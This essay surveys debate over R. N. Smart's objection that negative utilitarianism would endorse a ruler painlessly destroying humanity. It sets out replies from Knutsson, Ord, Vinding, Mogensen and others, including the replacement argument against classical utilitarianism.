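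As Knutsson reports it, James Griffin objected in 1979 that if happiness has no weight, nobody has a duty to make people happier, or to prevent a loss of happiness, even when doing so would require no sacrifice. Because this objection involves no killing, a right not to be killed would not answer it, though it would protect people from R. N. Smart's ruler. Like Watkins, Knutsson replies by changing the facts of the case. He says that in real life there is always some sacrifice, because the time could have gone to preventing severe suffering. He adds, fairly, that critics who refuse to consider unrealistic counterexamples to their own theory should not use them against negative utilitarianism.

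In 1978 R. I. Sikora argued that if the bad things in a life count against creating it and the good things do not count in favour, it is wrong to conceive anyone who will ever suffer, however good the life would be. This follows from the strong view for much the same reason as the ruler's duty does, but people who think that killing is wrong in itself cannot use that belief to explain it away, because no one is killed.

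### Whether an unwelcome implication can refute a principle

R. N. Smart's argument treats a moral principle like a scientific theory, which a single unacceptable consequence can refute. J. J. C. Smart apparently came to reject this view. According to the AI-generated abstract of his 1989 *Negative Utilitarianism* on the Stafforini website, he held that moral principles express higher-order attitudes and are not hypotheses that "unsatisfactory implications" can falsify. Someone can therefore remain committed to universal benevolence even if it conflicts with popular morality or has distressing results in extreme imaginary cases. An AI-generated abstract is weak evidence of his exact argument, but this one fits his 1973 remark that someone might accept negative utilitarianism despite its consequences.

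If he was right, the example of the ruler cannot show that negative utilitarianism is false, but it can help people discover what they care about. J. J. C. Smart addressed his 1973 essay to readers who already want happiness, or good consequences of some kind, for everybody. Such readers will object to the ruler because the ruler destroys happiness. Readers who feel only compassion for suffering do not have this objection, and the example gives them no reason to adopt it.

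He had good reason not to let examples decide the matter, because critics had also offered cases in which classical utilitarianism requires killing an innocent person. Knutsson cites the 1973 essay for the reply that such a killing may be less objectionable than it seems, or less objectionable than the other options or the implications of rival theories. A determined negative utilitarian could defend the ruler's destruction of humanity in the same way.

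But his view does not make the example worthless. Philosophers who think that moral judgments can be true or false may treat the judgment that the ruler acts wickedly as evidence, as R. N. Smart did. Even if principles only express attitudes, it is unclear why the more general attitude should always take priority. Someone who wants above all to end suffering, and then finds that this would mean killing everyone, may reasonably decide that the original attitude was too simple.

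### Popper's silence

Popper does not seem to have replied to R. N. Smart in print, and he marked no additions to the two notes on suffering when he revised *The Open Society* in 1962.

Shearmur suggests that Popper could have answered the charge that his proposal would sacrifice individuals to a collective end by appealing to his "protectionism", the view that the state exists to protect each citizen's liberty. Shearmur objects that Popper never explained what to do when protecting liberty conflicts with relieving suffering. But because Popper also agreed with Immanuel Kant that every individual is an end in himself, Shearmur thinks that liberty must come first, whereas R. N. Smart had assumed that relieving suffering does. If liberty comes first, the ruler may not use the weapon, however much suffering it would prevent.

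## Later challenges: the harm of being killed, and the comparison with classical utilitarianism

### Whether a painless death is an evil

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* described painless killing as a benefit to the victim on negative utilitarian assumptions. Erich Kadlec objected in *Popper's "Negative Utilitarianism"* (2008) that Smart had ignored the well-known fact that everybody, apart from a few people in extreme situations, likes to live and would regard being killed as the greatest evil anyone could do to them.

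Smart could have accepted this fact, and it helps explain why the ruler's act seems wicked. But strong negative utilitarianism counts only felt suffering, so Kadlec's objection helps negative utilitarians only if they change what they want to minimize. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* (2015) describes one such change, negative preference utilitarianism, which aims to minimize thwarted preferences. A preference here is anything a person wants to achieve or wants to be true, so it can be thwarted without anyone feeling disappointed. On this view, the ruler's weapon does great harm because it thwarts billions of people's wishes to go on living.

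Arrhenius and Bykvist had already given two answers to this reply in 1995. One was that a wish can be thwarted only if somebody has it, and after the explosion nobody exists. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* responds that past wishes count too, because the aim is to minimize unsatisfied preferences in the whole of history. This seems right, since otherwise killing people would thwart their strongest wish, yet that wish would not count as unsatisfied.

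But everybody dies eventually. If people never stop wanting to live, that wish is frustrated whenever they die, and the ruler only makes them die sooner. A negative utilitarian can respond by adopting another suggestion in the FAQ and treating living as a goal that people fulfil to different degrees. The earlier they die, the more of the goal remains unfulfilled.

Arrhenius and Bykvist also answered that destruction would still be the lesser evil, because survival would lead to more thwarted wishes in total. Suppose that being killed now thwarts wishes worth 50 units for each person, while an ordinary life contains 10 units of other thwarted wishes. If only the people now alive count, the ruler should spare them. But future people will have thwarted wishes too, and once there are more than four of them for each person alive today, survival leads to more than 50 units of thwarted wishes per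 living person, so the ruler has to use the weapon. This answer restores Smart's conclusion but, unlike his argument, depends on a forecast about future generations.

According to the FAQ, such a forecast should not count heavily against the theory, because any view on which something is bad will favour extinction in some imaginable future. That is true, and a classical utilitarian would prefer extinction to a future with more suffering than happiness. But a negative preference utilitarian would prefer extinction to a long future even if everyone in it were contented and left only a few wishes unfulfilled.

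### Adding autonomy or rights

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid Smart's conclusion by counting the frustration of two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and treating both frustrations as equally bad. On this view, if humanity chooses to continue and accepts the suffering involved, nobody has a duty to prevent it. Someone with a "Big Red Button" that would make everyone vanish must not press it, and people who want humanity to end may end only their own lives.

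Counting autonomy does not produce this result by itself. Many future generations will also have their autonomy frustrated, so a simple total could still favour destruction. Häyry avoids the total with a rule that postpones the verdict until a fuller ethical analysis when reducing some people's frustration would increase other people's. Häyry acknowledges that this rule is a side constraint, a limit on what one may do to bring about the best results. The appeal to humanity's choice is also doubtful, because a child dying in pain has not accepted anything. Häyry also still thinks that humanity would be wise to choose its own extinction, though it has no duty to do so, and many of Smart's readers would reject that view as well.

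In *Social choice and normative population theory*, Wolf (1996) proposed that the aim of minimizing suffering and deprivation should guide decisions about population, and then asked whether this would justify secretly and painlessly killing the most miserable people. A utilitarian could reply that others would find out and become more miserable and fearful, but Smart's ruler would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to find out. Wolf's more direct reply was that policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living, or whether those people should live or die.

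Adding a right not to be killed forbids the ruler to destroy humanity, but it gives up the claim that the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering. Smart was attacking that claim, so adding the right means accepting his argument against it. The ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Suppose an asteroid will painlessly destroy humanity unless the ruler deflects it. Someone who combines strong negative utilitarianism with a right not to be killed has no reason to deflect it, and a reason not to, because the impact would end all human suffering without anyone killing anybody. The theory would require the ruler to deflect it only if it also included a right to be rescued or gave some value to happiness or survival.

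### The replacement case

Smart claimed that classical utilitarianism "does better in these matters". Knutsson argues that it does not, because classical utilitarianism would require killing everyone if beings with greater total well-being could replace them.

In 1984, Dale Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected classical utilitarianism partly because it seems to give no grounds for objecting to painlessly killing everyone now alive and replacing them with equally happy people. If the replacements are equally happy, the killing is permissible but not required. In Knutsson's version, total happiness is higher after the replacement, so the killing is a duty. Knutsson complains that philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since 1984, although they still cite Smart's.

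In the earlier example, humanity's future contained 100 units of suffering and 300 of happiness. Suppose the ruler could also create replacements who would have 150 units of suffering and 500 of happiness:

| What the ruler does | Suffering | Happiness | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alive | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Kills and replaces everyone | 150 | 500 | 350 |
| Kills everyone without replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

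A classical utilitarian has to kill and replace everyone. A negative utilitarian prefers survival to replacement because it involves less suffering (100 rather than 150), but would most prefer to kill everyone without replacing them. So negative utilitarianism protects humanity here only if the ruler cannot kill people without replacing them.

Weak negative utilitarianism does not help, because no weight on suffering makes survival better than both replacement and destruction. Replacement is best if suffering counts less than about 3.33 times as much as happiness, and destruction is best above that. For example, if suffering counts double, survival is worth 100 and replacement 200, so someone who opposed Smart's ruler on this view would now have to support the killing. If suffering counts three and a half times as much as happiness, survival is worth −50, replacement −25 and destruction 0.

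Knutsson also imagines a paradise without suffering, whose inhabitants could be killed and replaced by slightly happier beings. If happiness would rise from 300 units to 301, a classical utilitarian would have to kill them all. So would a lexical negative utilitarian, who uses happiness to decide between outcomes with equal suffering. A strong negative utilitarian would not have to kill them, but could not object to it, even if no one replaced them.

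### Whether classical utilitarianism does better

J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only if they were a pessimist like Schopenhauer and thought that sentient beings are inevitably, or at least mostly, more miserable than happy. Knutsson objects that a classical utilitarian doesn't need to be that pessimistic. If nine people each have 10 units more happiness than suffering and a tenth person has 100 units more suffering than happiness, the total is −10, although nearly everyone is happy. Everyone alive today could also be happy while later generations are miserable. In the replacement case, nobody has to be miserable.

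R. N. Smart was nevertheless right about the choice he described, between letting humanity live and simply ending it. A classical utilitarian would end humanity only if its future contained more suffering than happiness. A negative utilitarian would end any such future too, because it contains some suffering, but would also end the future with 100 units of suffering and 300 of happiness. Knutsson finds it unclear what it means to say that classical utilitarianism requires killing everyone in "fewer" scenarios. The meaning is clear for Smart's two options, because a classical utilitarian would end only some of the futures that a negative utilitarian would end. This no longer holds when replacement is possible.

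It is harder to say which killing is worse. Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent bad things is among the least objectionable kinds, as when someone puts down an injured animal, shoots an attacker or fights a war to prevent more violence. He doubts that creating extra happiness could ever justify such a serious act. His examples do not quite fit Smart's ruler, whose victims mostly want to live and threaten nobody. Still, the ruler at least believes that the victims benefit, whereas in the replacement case they lose their lives for the sake of strangers.

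Other people may find replacement less troubling because something good remains. Knutsson quotes the classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that humans will one day be replaced by genetically improved beings and eventually by blissful robots. Tännsjö did not propose killing anyone, though, and his vision may appeal partly because people imagine a peaceful transition.

Classical and negative utilitarians could both say that good people should develop a character that makes them unable to kill everyone, since such people usually do the most good. Knutsson replies that the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard whenever it had the best results. He adds that both theories can use this defence equally well.

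Knutsson's more radical reason for giving happiness no weight is that he does not believe it exists. He says he has never noticed having an experience that was better than neutral, and that he mainly felt relief after major accomplishments. If he were right about everyone, all the figures for happiness in the table would be zero, and classical utilitarians would have to destroy humanity too. This would put the two theories on an equal footing, but only because Smart's conclusion would apply to both.

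### Ord, Vinding and the case against both theories

Ord still counts Smart's argument as an objection to negative utilitarianism, and he adds more ordinary cases. On the strong view, your mother's death would be about as good, apart from its effects on others, as removing all suffering from the rest of her life and letting her live in constant bliss. The best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives. The replacement case does not answer these objections. A classical utilitarian can say that your mother's death is bad because she loses years of happiness, at least if no equally happy person takes her place.

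Arrhenius and Bykvist also endorse Smart's argument, even though they consider themselves members of the negative utilitarian family. They can do so consistently because they give happiness some weight.

Magnus Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that classical utilitarianism has worse implications, because it would allow any amount of extreme suffering to make enough very happy people even happier. For example, a million units of torture would be justified if two billion happy people each gained a thousandth of a unit, because their gains would add up to two million. This objection involves no killing, so it applies even to people who are untroubled by replacement.

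Vinding also points out that Ord aimed to criticize the unequal treatment of happiness and suffering, not utilitarianism as such. A person can, like Wolf, believe that suffering matters more and also accept other values that forbid destroying the world. This is a good reply to Smart's argument, but not to Ord's examples of people who willingly accept some suffering for greater happiness, because those examples concern the unequal treatment itself.

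Popper seems to have answered R. N. Smart. According to Ord, he did so in an addendum to the second volume of *The Open Society*, where he supposed that Smart's conclusion would follow if minimizing suffering were the criterion of right action, but said he had meant minimizing suffering only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Vinding agrees that Popper was not a utilitarian, but denies that he limited this duty to public policy or that the addendum supports this reading. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also reports that Popper later disavowed the negative utilitarian interpretation.

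People who think it wrong to kill someone merely to improve the total can reject both theories, and will object to both the world-exploder and the ruler who replaces everyone. But rejecting classical utilitarianism does not always avoid the conclusion that such replacement is acceptable. *Repugnance and replacement*, an online essay, finds that many other views that judge acts mainly by their results would also permit killing people, even people with excellent lives, to make room for much better-off beings. One exception is presentism, under which only the interests of people who already exist count.

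### Recent uses of the argument

In *The weight of suffering* (2022, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024), Mogensen asks whether Smart's argument also threatens a more moderate view. On this view, some lives are so full of torture that adding even one makes the world worse, however many happy lives are added with it. Hedenius held a similar view.

Mogensen derives the view from two plausible claims. One is that a large enough number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that enough of these barely bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. Suppose that a single tortured life were no worse than 1,000 barely bad lives. Then two would be no worse than 2,000, three no worse than 3,000, and so on, which contradicts the claim about tortured lives. So even one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely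 bad ones. Now take any number of happy lives. Some number of barely bad lives, perhaps a billion, would outweigh them, and since one tortured life is worse than that billion, it outweighs them too. (The derivation also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the rankings are consistent, and that people who are unaffected make no difference.)

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with accepting this conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain some terrible lives. But he considers this objection weaker here than against strong negative utilitarianism. One could reserve the special status for lives so horrible that perhaps nobody will ever live one. The view also only ranks outcomes, so it does not imply that Smart's ruler should do anything.

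The first of these defences is fragile if the future is very large. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. Even if it took ten billion tortured lives to outweigh all possible happiness, each person's chance of being tortured would have to be below one in a billion billion to keep the expected number of such lives under ten billion. Mogensen therefore considers giving up one of the original claims instead, on the grounds that the best human lives may be so good that no number of barely bad lives could outweigh them.

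Two other papers from 2024, Karri Heikkinen's *Why Intergenerational Sufficientarianism Is Not Enough* and Calvin Baker's *Non-Archimedean Population Axiologies*, also seem to accept the reasoning behind Smart's argument. Mogensen has since discussed whether extinction might be good in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

In *Philosophical Considerations*, Mogensen examines a similar argument against the view that adding bad lives makes the world worse while adding good lives makes it neither better nor worse. Critics say this view favours extinction because it counts future misery but not future happiness. Mogensen shows that this does not follow. If the world contains one person whose well-being is 5, then on this view adding two people at 1 each does not make it worse. Adding them at −1 and 5 instead would plausibly be better, because one gains more than the other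 loses. So this second addition does not make the world worse than it was at the start, although one of the people added has a bad life. A strong negative utilitarian cannot use this defence, because it relies on one person's gain in happiness making up for another's suffering.
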